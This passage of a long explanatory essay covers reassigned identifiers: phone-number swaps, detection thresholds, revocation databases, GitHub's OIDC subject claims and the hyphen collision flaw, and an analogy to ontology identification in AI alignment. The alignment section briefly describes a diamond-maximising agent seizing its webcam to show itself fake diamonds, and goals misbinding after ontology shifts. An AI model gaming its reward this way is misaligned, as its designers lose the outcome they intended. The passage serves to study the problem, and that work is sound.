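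All these methods need a device or app that records detailed behaviour. If the new holder of a phone number never installs the clinic's app, the clinic sees only text replies and has no typing rhythm or gait to compare.

### Profiles that learn the wrong person

The usual remedy for drift is to update the profile with recent behaviour. This can hide a swap, because the new person's behaviour becomes part of the profile.

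Suppose that after each login, the clinic's software moves the recorded share of night logins 5% of the way towards the latest observation. The old owner's share was 10%, and the new owner's is 40%. After 30 logins, roughly when CUSUM would have raised its alarm with a fixed profile, the recorded share has risen to about 34%. Each further login then adds only about 0.01 to the score on average, compared with 0.31 at the start, so the alarm may come very late or never.

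*Biometric Backdoors* (2019) showed that an intruder could gradually get their own features accepted into another person's profile while the system's overall error rates hardly changed. A new owner can have the same effect without intending to, just by using the account.

Dibya and colleagues try to prevent such a takeover with a "trust anchor", a fixed reference for the profile. Their software scores each possible update by how well it separates the real user from impostors, then subtracts a penalty for its distance from the anchor. A large penalty keeps an intruder from moving the profile far, but it also makes the software reject real users who have changed, such as a patient whose hands are stiff after a stroke.

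A safer rule would be to update the profile only after the person has proved their identity in some other way. The clinic could do this at appointments, when staff can see who is typing. Parkinson and colleagues recommend managing drift through scheduled re-enrolment, which would also give the clinic a regular chance to notice a swap.

### Choosing a response

Since few alarms are certain, the response should depend on the cost of each possible mistake. Let *p* be the probability of a swap. Let $C_{\text{false}}$ be the cost of acting when the person is the same, and $C_{\text{missed}}$ the harm that the action would have prevented if the person is new. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{missed}}$. Acting is therefore better when

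$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

Suppose the clinic values the harm from treating a stranger as the patient at 500 units, and each response would prevent it.

| Response | Cost if the person is the same | Act when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Leave medication names out of texts | 1 | 0.2% |
| Ask for proof of identity | 10 | 2% |
| Start a new profile | 2,000 | 80% |

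Only the ranking of these harms by severity is realistic. A vague reminder is a small nuisance, while a new profile could separate a patient from a record of a drug allergy. After one alarm from the detector whose alarms are right 7% of the time, the clinic should remove medication names from its reminders and ask for proof, but keep the profile.

The rule also applies without a detector. At 4% a year, the probability that a number has been reassigned passes 0.2% about 18 days after the clinic last confirmed it, and 2% after about six months. With these thresholds, the clinic should leave medication names out of almost all its texts and confirm every number twice a year. A good detector would make some of these precautions unnecessary, because a week without an alarm divides the odds of a swap by about 20. In daily practice, that reassurance could be more useful than the alarms.

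Halme and Koivunen describe a version of the rule for evidence that arrives over time. It updates *p* after each observation, allowing for the chance that a change has just occurred, and raises an alarm when *p* passes a threshold. Albert Shiryaev proved in the 1960s that this is the best possible rule when the hazard rate is constant and known and the harm from a missed change grows steadily with the delay. His threshold accounts for the clinic's option to wait for another login before deciding, which the simple formula leaves out.

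The loss from a wrong response also depends on whether the clinic can undo it. If the clinic archives the old profile instead of deleting it, the profile can be restored when the patient returns. If archiving lowers the loss for wrongly starting a new profile from 2,000 to 100, the threshold falls from 80% to about 17%.

The US standards agency NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) recommend similar intermediate steps for online services. A service that detects possible fraud during a session should ask the user to prove their identity again, end the session or alert support staff. The guidelines say a service may monitor typing rhythm, among other things, but they require a privacy assessment first. A new owner hasn't agreed to any monitoring, and neither has a guest who speaks to a shared voice assistant.

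The proof must be something the new owner did not acquire with the identifier, so a code texted to the phone number would not work. NIST requires services to support at least two contact addresses for each account and to send notices of important changes to all of them except, in most cases, postal addresses. The clinic could therefore email the patient when it suspects that their phone number has changed, although the email address may also be out of date.

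Some services also make people wait before they can recover an account. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of how people log in to websites, Google does this so that the real user can refuse the request. The same survey notes that users often fail to recognise a malicious sign-in. After a swap, a waiting period helps only if the notice reaches the previous owner at another address.

### Who gets locked out

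If false alarms fell randomly, a rate of 1% a week would give about 41% of patients at least one in a year. Among 100,000 patients, there would be about 52,000 false alarms a year, while the detector would catch about 3,800 swaps. If the clinic locked the account after every alarm, it would lock out far more patients than strangers. Asking for proof of identity first would lock out fewer patients, but if the real patient couldn't complete the check in 5% of cases, about 2,600 false alarms a year would still end in a lockout.

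False alarms are more likely for people who log in infrequently. In the Telenor data, Wiefling and colleagues simulated attackers who logged in from the victim's country. At a setting that blocked 99% of these attackers, a typical daily user had to prove their identity at every fourth login, while people who logged in weekly or less often had to do so almost every time. Browsers and network addresses are more likely to change during a long gap, and a short history gives the system little to compare a new login with. Wiefling and colleagues warn that someone unexpectedly asked for proof after several months may be unable to provide it.

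Catching the last few intruders can also mean questioning users much more often. For users with 12 earlier logins, a setting that caught 68 of Telenor's 87 known takeovers would have questioned a typical user at every sixth login. Catching four more would have meant questioning them at more than half of their logins.

Wiefling and colleagues recommend a less strict setting for services whose users log in rarely. This reduces lockouts, but it also weakens detection for the accounts with the longest gaps between logins, whose phone numbers have had the most time to be reassigned. A clinic with many patients who rarely log in would do better to confirm their numbers on a schedule and to let anyone who fails an online check prove their identity in person or by calling from another number.

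## Can issuers and identifier design make a swap visible?

A detector that relies on behaviour has to infer a swap from weak evidence, and in the imagined clinic only about 7% of the alarms were right. The carrier has a record of the day the patient gave up the number, so it doesn't need to infer the swap. Issuers can share this information with the services that rely on their identifiers. They can also design identifiers so that a new holder never gets exactly the same one as the previous holder.

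### The US Reassigned Numbers Database

The FCC's database, which opened in November 2021, records the date each US number was last permanently disconnected. A caller submits a number and a past date when it was reasonably certain that the number reached the right person. *Reassigned Number Database*, a guide from Interactive Marketing Solutions, a company that submits queries for callers, lists the possible answers.

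| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Yes | The carrier disconnected the number on or after the submitted date. |
| No | The last disconnection came before the submitted date, or the database has none on record and the date is 27 January 2021 or later. |
| No data | The database has no disconnection on record, and the date is before 27 January 2021. |

Suppose a patient last confirmed a number in March 2024, and the carrier disconnected it in June 2025. A query with the March date returns "yes". If the clinic instead submits the date of its latest delivered text, in October 2025, the query returns "no" because the disconnection came earlier, even though that text went to a stranger. The clinic therefore has to record when the patient last confirmed the number, and it shouldn't count a delivered message as confirmation.

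Carriers report disconnections on the 15th of each month. The database updates on the 16th, according to *Reassigned Number*, a help page from Twilio, a messaging company that offers access to it. If a patient gives up a number on 16 April, the carrier reports it by 15 May, and the 45-day aging period keeps the number idle until 31 May. A clinic that checked its whole list on the 17th of every month would therefore learn of the change two weeks before a stranger could get the number.

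The database detects only disconnections. It returns "no" if a clerk mistypes a digit and the resulting number has belonged to the same stranger for ten years, or if a patient gives a phone to a relative and keeps paying the bill.

Callers must agree in writing to use the database only to make lawful calls or send lawful texts. Twilio suggests checking a number before texting password-reset instructions to it, which would stop some of the account takeovers that Lee and Narayanan describe. But a website that wanted to delete stale recovery numbers without texting anyone might not be allowed to use the database.

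To protect privacy, the database contains no names, and callers see only the answer, not the disconnection date. A caller could still find the date by submitting the same number with different dates and halving the range each time. About a dozen queries would identify the day among the roughly 2,100 since January 2021. Callers pay for queries, so doing this for many numbers would be expensive.

Callers also have a legal reason to use it. If the database wrongly returns "no", a caller who relied on it can avoid liability for the unwanted call. The FCC (2021) told callers in a notice that this protection doesn't apply after a "yes". It also doesn't help a patient whose medication reminder has gone to a stranger.

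Interactive Marketing Solutions reported that after almost three years, around late 2024, the database contained 480 million numbers and had processed over 4 billion queries. An earlier version of the company's page listed 380 million numbers and 1 billion queries after almost two years. Between the two versions, the reported number of avoided calls and texts to the wrong person rose from 46 million to 265 million. If these correspond to "yes" answers from the database, about 7% of queries in the third year found a disconnected number.

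The database also gained about 100 million numbers that year, nearly three times the FCC's old estimate of 35 million disconnections. Robocallers who discard numbers after a single call may account for much of the difference.

### India's revocation list

India tells banks which mobile numbers have been permanently disconnected. In 2019, carriers began sending a monthly list of these numbers to the telecoms regulator, TRAI. TRAI's *Order under section 12 of the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act* (2024) reports that by June 2024 the telecoms department was offering the list in near real time, with the date and reason for each disconnection, and that 452 banks and financial institutions had joined its platform. TRAI's own public list ended in early 2025.

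A bank can download the list, flag any customer whose number is on it, and ask that customer for a new number. According to the government page *Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI)*, this keeps the bank from sending one-time passwords to somebody else. India's central bank, the RBI, recommended the list to banks in *Prevention of financial frauds perpetrated using voice calls and SMS* (2025). It also told them to verify customers before updating their numbers and to watch the linked accounts for signs of fraud.

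Payment apps use the list too. The Paypers' *NPCI issues an addendum to its previous circular* reports that, from April 2025, banks and apps on UPI, an Indian instant-payment system, had to update their records against it at least once a week. In April 2026 the government agreed to share the list with the securities regulator so brokers could check investors' numbers, according to a Ministry of Communications press release (2026). At the time, the platform connected more than 1,400 organisations.

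The Indian list reveals much more than the American database. Its reasons for disconnection include forged documents and suspected cybercrime as well as long disuse, and members can see these reasons even for people who were never their customers. A bank could also apply the list to the wrong person if it doesn't compare dates. For example, a carrier might disconnect a fraudster's number in March, and an honest subscriber might get it in August.

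India's October 2025 rules add a platform that checks whether a phone number belongs to the person a service has on record, as the Ministry of Communications explained in *Department of Telecommunications' Amendment to Telecommunication Cyber Security (TCS) Rules, 2025* (2025). This could catch a mistyped digit, which a list of disconnected numbers can't. But it could also reject a patient whose phone is registered in a spouse's name.

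CUTS's *The cost of telecom cyber security*, an analysis of the effects on consumers and small businesses, objects to the rules over cost and privacy. It says banks and online platforms must check numbers, whereas the trade report *DoT notifies amended cybersecurity rules* says checking is voluntary for banks.

### PyPI's check for expiring domains

PyPI, the public library of Python software, can find out when an email address's domain is about to become available, though it can't find out from a mail server that the address has a new owner. When a domain expires, the owner typically has a grace period of up to 45 days to renew it at the normal price. The owner then has 30 days to recover it for a higher fee, and the registry releases it five days after that.

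PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes daily checks of every domain in its users' email addresses. When a domain enters the 30-day recovery period, PyPI stops treating addresses at that domain as verified and stops sending them password resets. It does this about 35 days before a stranger could register the domain, so even a monthly check would usually be in time.

Such an attack had already succeeded in 2022 against ctx, a small Python library on PyPI. The attacker bought the expired domain of the maintainer's email address, reset the maintainer's password, and published versions that collected secrets from users' computers.

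Between early June and August 2025, PyPI withdrew verification from over 1,800 email addresses, about 1,500 of them in an initial batch. Most of the domains in these addresses may never have attracted a malicious buyer, so the total is not a count of prevented attacks. Accounts active since the start of 2024 also have a second login step, so an attacker could not take them over with a password reset alone.

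PyPI doesn't detect when a domain is transferred without expiring, because it assumes the buyer and seller are cooperating. Someone who buys a failed startup's domain directly from its founders would therefore pass the check. PyPI advises users with their own domain to add a second email address from a well-known provider such as Gmail.

### Adding a counter to a reused name

An issuer's notice that an identifier now refers to something else helps only the services that check for it. Programmers who reuse memory addresses solved a similar problem by making the identifier itself show the change.

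Threads are parts of a program that can run at the same time and share data. Suppose several threads share a stack, a list in which items are added and removed only at the top. The stack holds items at addresses A, B and C, from top to bottom. Thread 1 starts to remove A. It first reads that B is next, and its second step is to make B the new top if A is still on top. Before that second step, thread 2 makes three changes.

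| Event | Address on top | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Thread 1 reads the top | A | 7 |
| Thread 2 removes A and frees its memory | B | 8 |
| Thread 2 removes B and frees its memory | C | 9 |
| Thread 2 adds a new item, which gets A's old address | A | 10 |

Thread 1 now finds address A at the top, as expected, and makes B the top of the stack. But B is no longer in the stack, and its memory may already hold something else. Thread 1 read the same address both times, although the item stored there had changed. This is called the *ABA problem*, after the sequence of values at the top.

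The usual remedy is to store a counter with the address and increase it at every change. If Thread 1 read (A, 7) earlier and now finds (A, 10), it starts again. The processor has to compare both values in one step, or another thread could change one of them in between. A counter can also run out of values and start over. A 16-bit counter does this after 65,536 changes, so the check misses the changes made during a pause only if their number is an exact multiple of 65,536.

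A name combined with a permanent number works the same way. The issuer can keep reusing the name as long as it gives each holder a number it never reuses. The relying service stores both, so it can detect a new holder because their number doesn't match the stored one. In Saltzer's terms, the pair doesn't have to come from a limited context, even though the name does.

Adding one digit to US phone numbers would distinguish ten successive holders of each number. If 4% to 7% of numbers change holders each year, a holder keeps a number for about 14 to 25 years on average, so the digit would typically last more than a century. Lengthening every number would be very expensive, but the Reassigned Numbers Database provides much the same check without changing the numbers, using the disconnection date instead of an extra digit.

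Mills and Kucherawy's email standard also uses a date, the one on which the sender last knew who owned the mailbox. The receiving server checks it at delivery, so the sender doesn't need a separate query and there is no gap between checking an address and using it. But a mail server that doesn't support the standard may ignore the date and deliver a password reset to the new owner.

### GitHub's permanent numbers

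GitHub's 2026 change adds permanent numbers to the names in the `sub` field, which cloud providers check before giving a workflow access. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* gives these examples for a project's main branch:

- Old: `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:ref:refs/heads/main`
- New: `repo:octo-org@123456/octo-repo@456789:ref:refs/heads/main`

The number 123456 identifies the owner's account and 456789 identifies the project. If the owner deletes both and someone else registers the same names, the new account and project get different numbers. The standard for these tokens has always forbidden issuers to reassign a `sub`, so the old format could violate it whenever someone reused a name.

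GitHub (2026) applies the new format automatically to projects created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026. Other projects keep the old format unless their owners switch. The change doesn't cover GitHub Enterprise Server, the version companies run on their own machines.

The new default leaves existing projects alone, but it still protects many forgotten permissions. Suppose a company deleted its "payment-service" project years ago, and its AWS account still trusts the old `sub`. An attacker who registers the abandoned username today has to create a new project, whose tokens contain numbers that don't match the old permission. AWS therefore refuses them without the company having to do anything.

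A project that an attacker recreated before the deadline still has the old format. GitHub's announcement also doesn't mention renamed accounts. If renaming an account leaves its projects in the old format, an attacker who already owns a project called "payment-service" could rename their account to the abandoned username.

### How a hyphen nearly defeated the change

GitHub's first version of the format joined each name and number with a hyphen, which names can also contain. On 23 April 2026, the day GitHub announced the format, a researcher at the security company BoostSecurity noticed that two different owners could therefore have the same `sub`.

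If an organisation called "octocat" with the number 123456 owned a project called "my-repo" with the number 456789, the project's `sub` under the new format would have begun `repo:octocat-123456/my-repo-456789`. An attacker could have registered an organisation actually named "octocat-123456", created a project named "my-repo-456789", and kept the old format, which added no numbers. The attacker's `sub` would then have begun with the same text.

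BoostSecurity Labs' *Sleeper Squats* (2026) describes how an attack would have worked. The attacker registers the matching names and waits. When the real organisation switches to the new format, GitHub's settings page shows the new text with instructions to copy it into the organisation's cloud permissions. From then on, the cloud provider accepts the attacker's tokens as well as the organisation's, because GitHub has signed both. Some companies trust every project that an organisation owns, so an attacker targeting them needs to copy only the organisation's name and number.

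The flaw could have been more dangerous than the one GitHub was trying to fix. The original flaw affected only abandoned names, while the hyphen exposed active organisations, including the largest. Somebody had already registered "aws-2232217" when the researcher tested the idea. The researcher reported the flaw on 24 April, and GitHub withdrew the feature about an hour later. BoostSecurity Labs found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw.

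GitHub replaced the hyphen with "@", which can't appear in its usernames or project names, so nobody can register a name that looks like another name joined to a number. Any system that combines several values into one string must also ensure that different values never produce the same string.

PyPI avoided the problem by checking the owner's number, which GitHub's tokens also contain as a separate field, instead of comparing the combined text. It checks the number when a workflow requests permission to publish a package.

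### Binding to a key

A permanent number is reliable only if the issuer never reuses it. A cryptographic key lets a service recognise the same holder without trusting the issuer. The holder keeps a private key and gives out a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature was made with the private key, so a stranger who acquires the holder's name or address still can't produce a valid signature.

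When a user first connects to a server over SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers, the user's computer stores the server's public key. If the server at that address later presents a different key, the standard software displays a prominent warning and refuses to connect. This check detects deliberate impersonation, and also detects when a cloud provider has reassigned the address to another customer. It doesn't verify that the first connection reached the right server.

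Signal and WhatsApp attach a key to each user's phone number. If a patient's number passes to a stranger who installs the same app, the app creates a new key and can notify the patient's contacts that the security code for that number has changed. The old messages don't move with the number, because they are on the patient's phone or in a backup that can't be opened with the number alone.

The notice looks the same whether a contact has a new phone or the number has a new owner. Suppose that out of 100 contacts, 30 replace their phone or reinstall the app in a year and get a new key, while four lose their number to someone who also uses the app. Four of the 34 notices, or about 12%, then involve a new person. That is better than the clinic's 7%, but most people would probably learn to ignore the notices. Contacts can check by comparing codes in person, although few are likely to do this every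 time a friend buys a phone.

Servers have the same difficulty. In March 2023 GitHub replaced one of its SSH keys because it had accidentally published the private key. Users then saw the same warning that an impostor would have triggered. They could check the new key against the one GitHub had published on its website, but they could also delete the old key and reconnect without checking.

### Binding to content

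The identifier of a file, a model or a piece of software can be computed from its contents. A *hash function* turns any amount of data into a short string, such as 256 bits, and changing even one character of the data produces a completely different string. With a secure hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Someone who requests a file by its hash can therefore detect any substitution by computing the hash of the file that arrives and comparing it with the one they requested.

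*Pinning* means recording the exact version a program should use, ideally by its hash. Version names are weaker because whoever controls a project can often point them at different code. In March 2025 attackers gained access to tj-actions/changed-files, a tool used in more than 20,000 GitHub projects, and pointed its version names at malicious code. Projects that requested "v35" got the malicious code, while those that had pinned an earlier hash still got the original.

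Pinning also blocks welcome changes. If the pinned version has a security flaw, the program keeps the flaw until someone reviews and approves an update. Many teams use software to propose these updates, but a team that accepts every proposal without review loses much of the benefit of pinning.

A hash also helps little with a service that runs on someone else's computer. The clinic can download an open model, run it, and use the hash to check that the model file is the one it tested. But if it sends questions to a provider, the provider could report the right hash and run a different model.

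### Broken access and easier tracking

If swaps are made visible, some legitimate changes will look like swaps. In *GitHub Actions OIDC Immutable Subject Claims*, the UK Ministry of Justice warns its staff that when a project adopts the new format, its workflows may lose access to Microsoft's cloud until an administrator updates the permission. GitHub's format also keeps the names alongside the numbers, so renaming a project changes its `sub` even though the project is the same. A service that compared only the numbers would not be affected by the renaming.

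Losing access to money is worse than a broken workflow, which is usually a nuisance that a technical team can fix. Business Today's *UPI users alert* (2025) warned that people with inactive numbers would lose access to payment apps such as Google Pay and PhonePe until they updated their details with their bank. India's list includes numbers that carriers disconnected because nobody had topped them up, so the rule may do the most harm to people with little money. It would be fairer to block texted codes immediately but let these customers prove their identity another way, just as a service could ask for more proof when Google's `sub` changes.

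Permanent identifiers can also make people easier to track. Someone who changes their username to escape a harasser is still easy to find if the same public number appears next to both names. GitHub's account numbers are public, so an attacker could have looked up the number to put after the hyphen.

An issuer can avoid most of this by giving each relying service a different permanent number for the same person. The standard behind "Sign in with Google" and GitHub's tokens allows issuers to compute one as

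$$\text{sub} = H(\text{service},\ \text{account},\ \text{secret})$$

where *H* is a hash function and only the issuer knows the secret. The clinic would see the same number for a patient at every login, and a new account with the same email address would get a different one. A shop would see another number for the same patient, so the clinic and the shop couldn't use these numbers to match their records. They could still match them by email address or phone number if the patient had given both of them the same one.

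## Is ontology identification in AI alignment the same problem?

A phone company records who has each number, so it can tell a clinic when a number has been reassigned. Nobody keeps a similar record of what the terms in an AI system's goals refer to. Suppose a designer builds an agent to make diamonds, and the agent later learns that its original model of matter was wrong. Its goal still contains the old description of a diamond, which may not match anything in the new model.

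An agent's *ontology* is the set of kinds of thing it uses to represent the world, such as atoms or people. *Ontology identification* is the problem of making the agent's goal keep picking out the same things in the world when its ontology changes. It resembles the problem of reassigned phone numbers because the stored goal, like a phone number in a patient's file, can stay exactly the same while it stops applying to the intended thing. But here the change is in the agent's ontology rather than in who holds the number, and there may be no fact about how to correct the goal. Writers on ontology identification don't seem to have compared it with reassigned identifiers, so the comparison below is an analogy, not an established result.

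### The diamond maximiser

The standard example is an imaginary agent that tries to make as much diamond as possible. In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. He chose diamond because, unlike human happiness, it has a precise physical definition. He also gives the agent practically unlimited computing power. If nobody can specify a working diamond maximiser even then, the difficulty of giving an AI system the right goal can't come only from the complexity of human values.

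Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a web page written mainly by Yudkowsky, describes two obstacles to defining something like a diamond for an AI agent. The designers may not know what the world is ultimately made of, so a definition that mentions protons could fail if protons turn out to be something unexpected. Even if they know exactly what a diamond is, they may not know how the agent's model represents one.

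The second obstacle is clearest with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its sensory input. It gives the most weight to simple programs that have predicted the input well. If the input comes from a webcam, the designers know that each program's output is a prediction of the webcam's next bits, but they don't know what anything inside the program means. One program might track the position of every atom in the room, while another predicts the same pictures in a completely different way. A rule that counted diamonds correctly in the first program's memory would produce nonsense when applied to the second.

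Arbital gives the extreme example of a program that predicts the webcam's bits by simulating a whole universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and makes the predictions. To count the diamonds in the real world, the designers' rule would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation, and work out what it thinks about diamonds.

The designers could avoid all this by rewarding the agent whenever its webcam shows a diamond. But then the agent could take control of the webcam and show itself pictures of diamonds without making any.

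### An agent that knows only classical atoms

Arbital then describes hypothetical designers who make the agent's model readable. They know chemistry but don't know about the atomic nucleus, so they let the agent consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. The model represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6, with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The amount of diamond is the number of type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four others of type 6. Each universe also comes with a rule for working out what the webcam would show.

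On every turn, the agent does three things:

1. It compares each universe's predictions with what the webcam shows, and raises the probability of those that predicted well.
2. For each action it could take, it counts the diamond that would later exist in each universe.
3. It averages these counts, weighted by the universes' probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average.

As long as the evidence fits classical chemistry, the universes the agent considers most likely have type-6 objects where the real world has carbon atoms, so the agent should make real diamonds.

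Then the webcam shows an experiment in which an atom splits. A human chemist would conclude that atoms have parts, but the agent can't, because every universe it can consider is made of indivisible atoms. The simplest such universe that fits the evidence contains an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam.

In that universe, the diamonds on the agent's workbench are only data in a simulation. They contain no type-6 objects, so they don't count toward the agent's goal. The agent now tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the imaginary computer. Arbital says it isn't obvious what the agent would do, but it would have no reason to make the diamonds its designers wanted.

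Arbital also describes this failure in terms of what the agent cares about. Imagine a second agent that does believe in nuclear physics but assigns the same value, *c*, to every nuclear universe, whatever happens in it. Let ε be the small probability it still gives to universes with indivisible carbon, and let $D_a$ be the diamond it expects in those universes if it takes action *a*. The value of the action is

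$$V(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,c + \varepsilon D_a$$

and the difference between two actions is

$$V(a) - V(b) = \varepsilon\,(D_a - D_b)$$

If the second agent's actions don't affect ε, the nuclear universes don't affect its choice. Even if ε is one in a trillion, it chooses whichever action produces the most diamond in the improbable universes, as the first agent does. Considering a universe impossible and being indifferent to everything in it therefore lead to the same behaviour.

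Today's designers know about nuclear physics, so they wouldn't make this mistake. But physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something else may underlie them. According to Arbital, a realistic agent is also likely to have trouble long before it discovers new physics. It would think about an aeroplane in terms of wings for some purposes and atoms for others, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

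In a comment on the page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the problem seems to come from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world, which he considers an obvious dead end for any realistic goal. An agent that had learned a concept such as "programmer" from experience could presumably use the same learning process to identify programmers again after its model of physics changed.

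This is a strong objection to treating the atomic agent as a forecast, because designers of current AI systems train neural networks and don't write "type 6" into them. But a learned concept can also be attached to the wrong thing from the start, such as pictures of diamonds. Christiano accepted that there is some real problem about getting agents to care about things in the world, but doubted that the diamond example was a good way to approach it.

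### Rebinding and carbon-14

*Rebinding* means reattaching an existing goal, permission or profile to a referent after the old binding has failed. Suppose the diamond agent could adopt nuclear physics. Its new model would contain protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 objects, so the diamond count under the old goal would be zero whatever the agent did. The common-sense fix is to replace "type 6" with "a nucleus with six protons". When Yudkowsky wrote the Arbital page, he knew of no general formula that would make an agent make this replacement.

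Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), distinguishes several kinds of case, which vary in difficulty. Sometimes a law connects the old category to the new theory, as when physicists explained heat by the motion of molecules, and the agent can use that law to translate its goal. Translation is harder if one category corresponds to many physical arrangements. Pain, for example, may involve different brain activity in different people. The hardest cases are those where the new theory replaces the old concept, as Einstein's physics replaced Newton's concept of mass.

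Even the translation of "carbon" is ambiguous. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight neutrons. It forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. If an agent had never heard of neutrons, nothing in its goal determines whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

Learning more physics won't necessarily settle whether a carbon-14 diamond counts as a diamond, because the agent could know everything about carbon-14 and still have two reasonable answers. It counts if the agent's goal is defined by chemical structure, but perhaps not if the goal is to have exactly the material that the agent's designers had in mind. Arbital therefore describes rebinding as a question of values as well as facts.

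Yudkowsky's own definition avoids the question by allowing a carbon atom to have any number of neutrons, which he could write only because he already knew about neutrons. His definition also measures how long the atoms remain diamond. Carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so a carbon-14 diamond counts while it lasts but is worth less than an ordinary one. A definition that counted only the diamonds existing tomorrow would value the two almost equally.

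Arbital compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees. People are used to caring about whole human minds, and then they learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees share some of them. Scientists could agree on every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about how much its interests matter. A designer who replaced "person" in an AI system's goal with a list of mental abilities would be deciding how much those interests matter, possibly without noticing.

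### How the two problems compare

An ontology shift changes the agent's categories and can happen without any change in the world, unlike a referent swap, in which the number comes to refer to something else while the number itself and the system's categories stay the same.

| | Referent swap | Ontology shift |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A patient's number passes to a stranger | An agent replaces indivisible atoms with nuclei and electrons |
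| What changes | The person the number reaches | The agent's categories |
| What stays in storage | The patient's file | The goal of counting type-6 objects |
| Who might notice | The phone company or the new subscriber | The agent, or developers who can read its model |
| What settles the repair | Usually a record of who has the number | Sometimes a scientific law, sometimes only a decision about values |

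The atomic agent is an unusual case because its categories can't change, so it fails when the evidence requires new ones. An agent that could adopt new categories would avoid the imaginary computer, but it would need to rebind its goal to them.

Ordinary software has a modest version of an ontology shift. When a company recomputes the codes its recommender uses for products, the products stay the same but the recommender's categories change. Baikalov and colleagues renamed the new codes after the old ones, which is a simple form of rebinding. The company can test the result by checking whether its recommendations improve. A diamond maximiser has no comparable test unless someone has already decided what counts as diamond.

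The problems are less distinct when an agent's surroundings change too. Pärnpuu describes an agent in the second row of a four-by-four grid. It can move only left and right, and its goal is to reach the right end. At first, the last square of its row is as far right as any square in the grid. Then the top row gets a fifth square, which the agent can't reach. The wording of the goal could now refer to either the end of the agent's row or the rightmost square in the grid.

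Pärnpuu treats such cases as part of ontology identification. He cites the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, who described an AI system's failures outside its training environment as ontological crises. This is the closest either of them comes to a referent swap, since the goal stays the same while the world changes. But in the grid, no one reassigns the goal the way a phone company reassigns a number to a new customer.

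The two problems differ most in how they can be repaired. If two people claim the same phone number, the carrier's records normally show who has it now. The right repair may still be difficult, but the clinic and the carrier agree on what they are trying to find out. The word "diamond" has no issuer whose records could settle what it refers to. The AI system's designers can say what they meant, but they may never have considered whether carbon-14 counts, and two designers might give different answers. People have disagreed for centuries about what counts as a "person".

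A goal may also turn out to have no referent. In Pärnpuu's example, someone who has no sister asks an AI system to find their sister. A disconnected phone number also reaches nobody for a while, but the carrier can tell callers that it is disconnected. The AI system might keep searching, or settle on whoever best fits the description.

The two problems can be equally hard to notice. Pärnpuu reproduces a table in which Armstrong ranked the possible effects of an ontological crisis by danger. Armstrong sees no danger if the world becomes incomprehensible to the AI system. He rates a crisis that adds a lot of noise to the system's goal as the most dangerous, because people would have difficulty detecting the change. Similarly, a clinic notices a disconnected phone number more easily than one that a stranger now answers.

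### How "Madagascar" came to mean the island

Philosophers of language have studied changes of referent that no issuer records. In 1973, Gareth Evans used the name "Madagascar" to argue against the causal theory of names. On that theory, a name refers to whatever people first gave it to, provided that each new speaker intends to use it as earlier speakers did. Noonan, in *The Problem of Reference Change*, stresses that the referent in Evans's example changed even though everyone was trying to preserve it.

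The history is more complicated than Evans's version. *Notes on Marco Polo*, a scholarly commentary, argues that Polo was describing Mogadishu, on the African mainland, because he placed it between Socotra and Zanzibar, which doesn't fit Madagascar. He called it an island, perhaps because the Arabic word *jazirah* can mean "island" or "peninsula". Copyists then garbled the name. In the late 15th century, the mapmaker Martin Behaim put an island called Madagascar on his globe, and by the mid-16th century people were applying the name to the real island, which Europeans had called San Lorenzo. *Notes on Marco Polo* attributes the island's name to a clerical error, much like the mistyped digit that links a patient's file to a stranger.

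Some philosophers deny that the referent of "Madagascar" changed. Santambrogio (2014), in *Did Madagascar undergo a change in referent?*, argues that people created a new name. The copying errors make this fairly plausible, because the garbled form had never been the local name for Mogadishu. The same reply wouldn't help with a recycled phone number, because even if we called it a new number with the same digits, the clinic's software would still match it to the old file.

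Evans's explanation was that speakers associate a body of information, or *dossier*, with a name, and that the name refers to the dominant source of that information. In one of his examples, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Many years later a hermit arrives, and a few old villagers mistake him for Turnip. Younger villagers learn the name from them and use it for the hermit. Once the old villagers have died, "Turnip" may refer to the hermit, if most of what people believe about "Turnip" comes from him. But if the old villagers passed on enough important stories about the young man, the name may still refer to him.

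In the clinic example, the number reaches someone else as soon as the carrier reassigns it, but the patient's file is a dossier whose dominant source remains the patient for some time. The harm comes from using the number to find the file. If the software keeps updating the file from the stranger's replies, the stranger gradually becomes its dominant source, as the hermit can for the younger villagers.

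Saul Kripke, whose work inspired the causal theory, replied that a community's habit of using a name for something can override its older intention to follow earlier speakers. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson 2022) defends the causal theory differently, suggesting that later events can determine whether an utterance was a mistake or the unintended start of a new naming practice. Someone who called the island "Madagascar" might have been wrong if nobody else had adopted that use.

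These accounts are reasonable for language, where it matters most that people understand one another now. They would be a poor standard for an AI system's goal, where the designers' original intention should usually count for more than later usage. If an agent began calling glass "diamond" and everyone around it did the same, the meaning of the word might have changed, but the agent would still have failed to make what its designers wanted.

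### Thoughts that change without any inner sign

Evans's example concerns words that pass between people, while the *slow-switching* argument concerns one person's thoughts. The argument assumes *externalism*, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's environment. Many philosophers accept this view, though some reject or restrict it.

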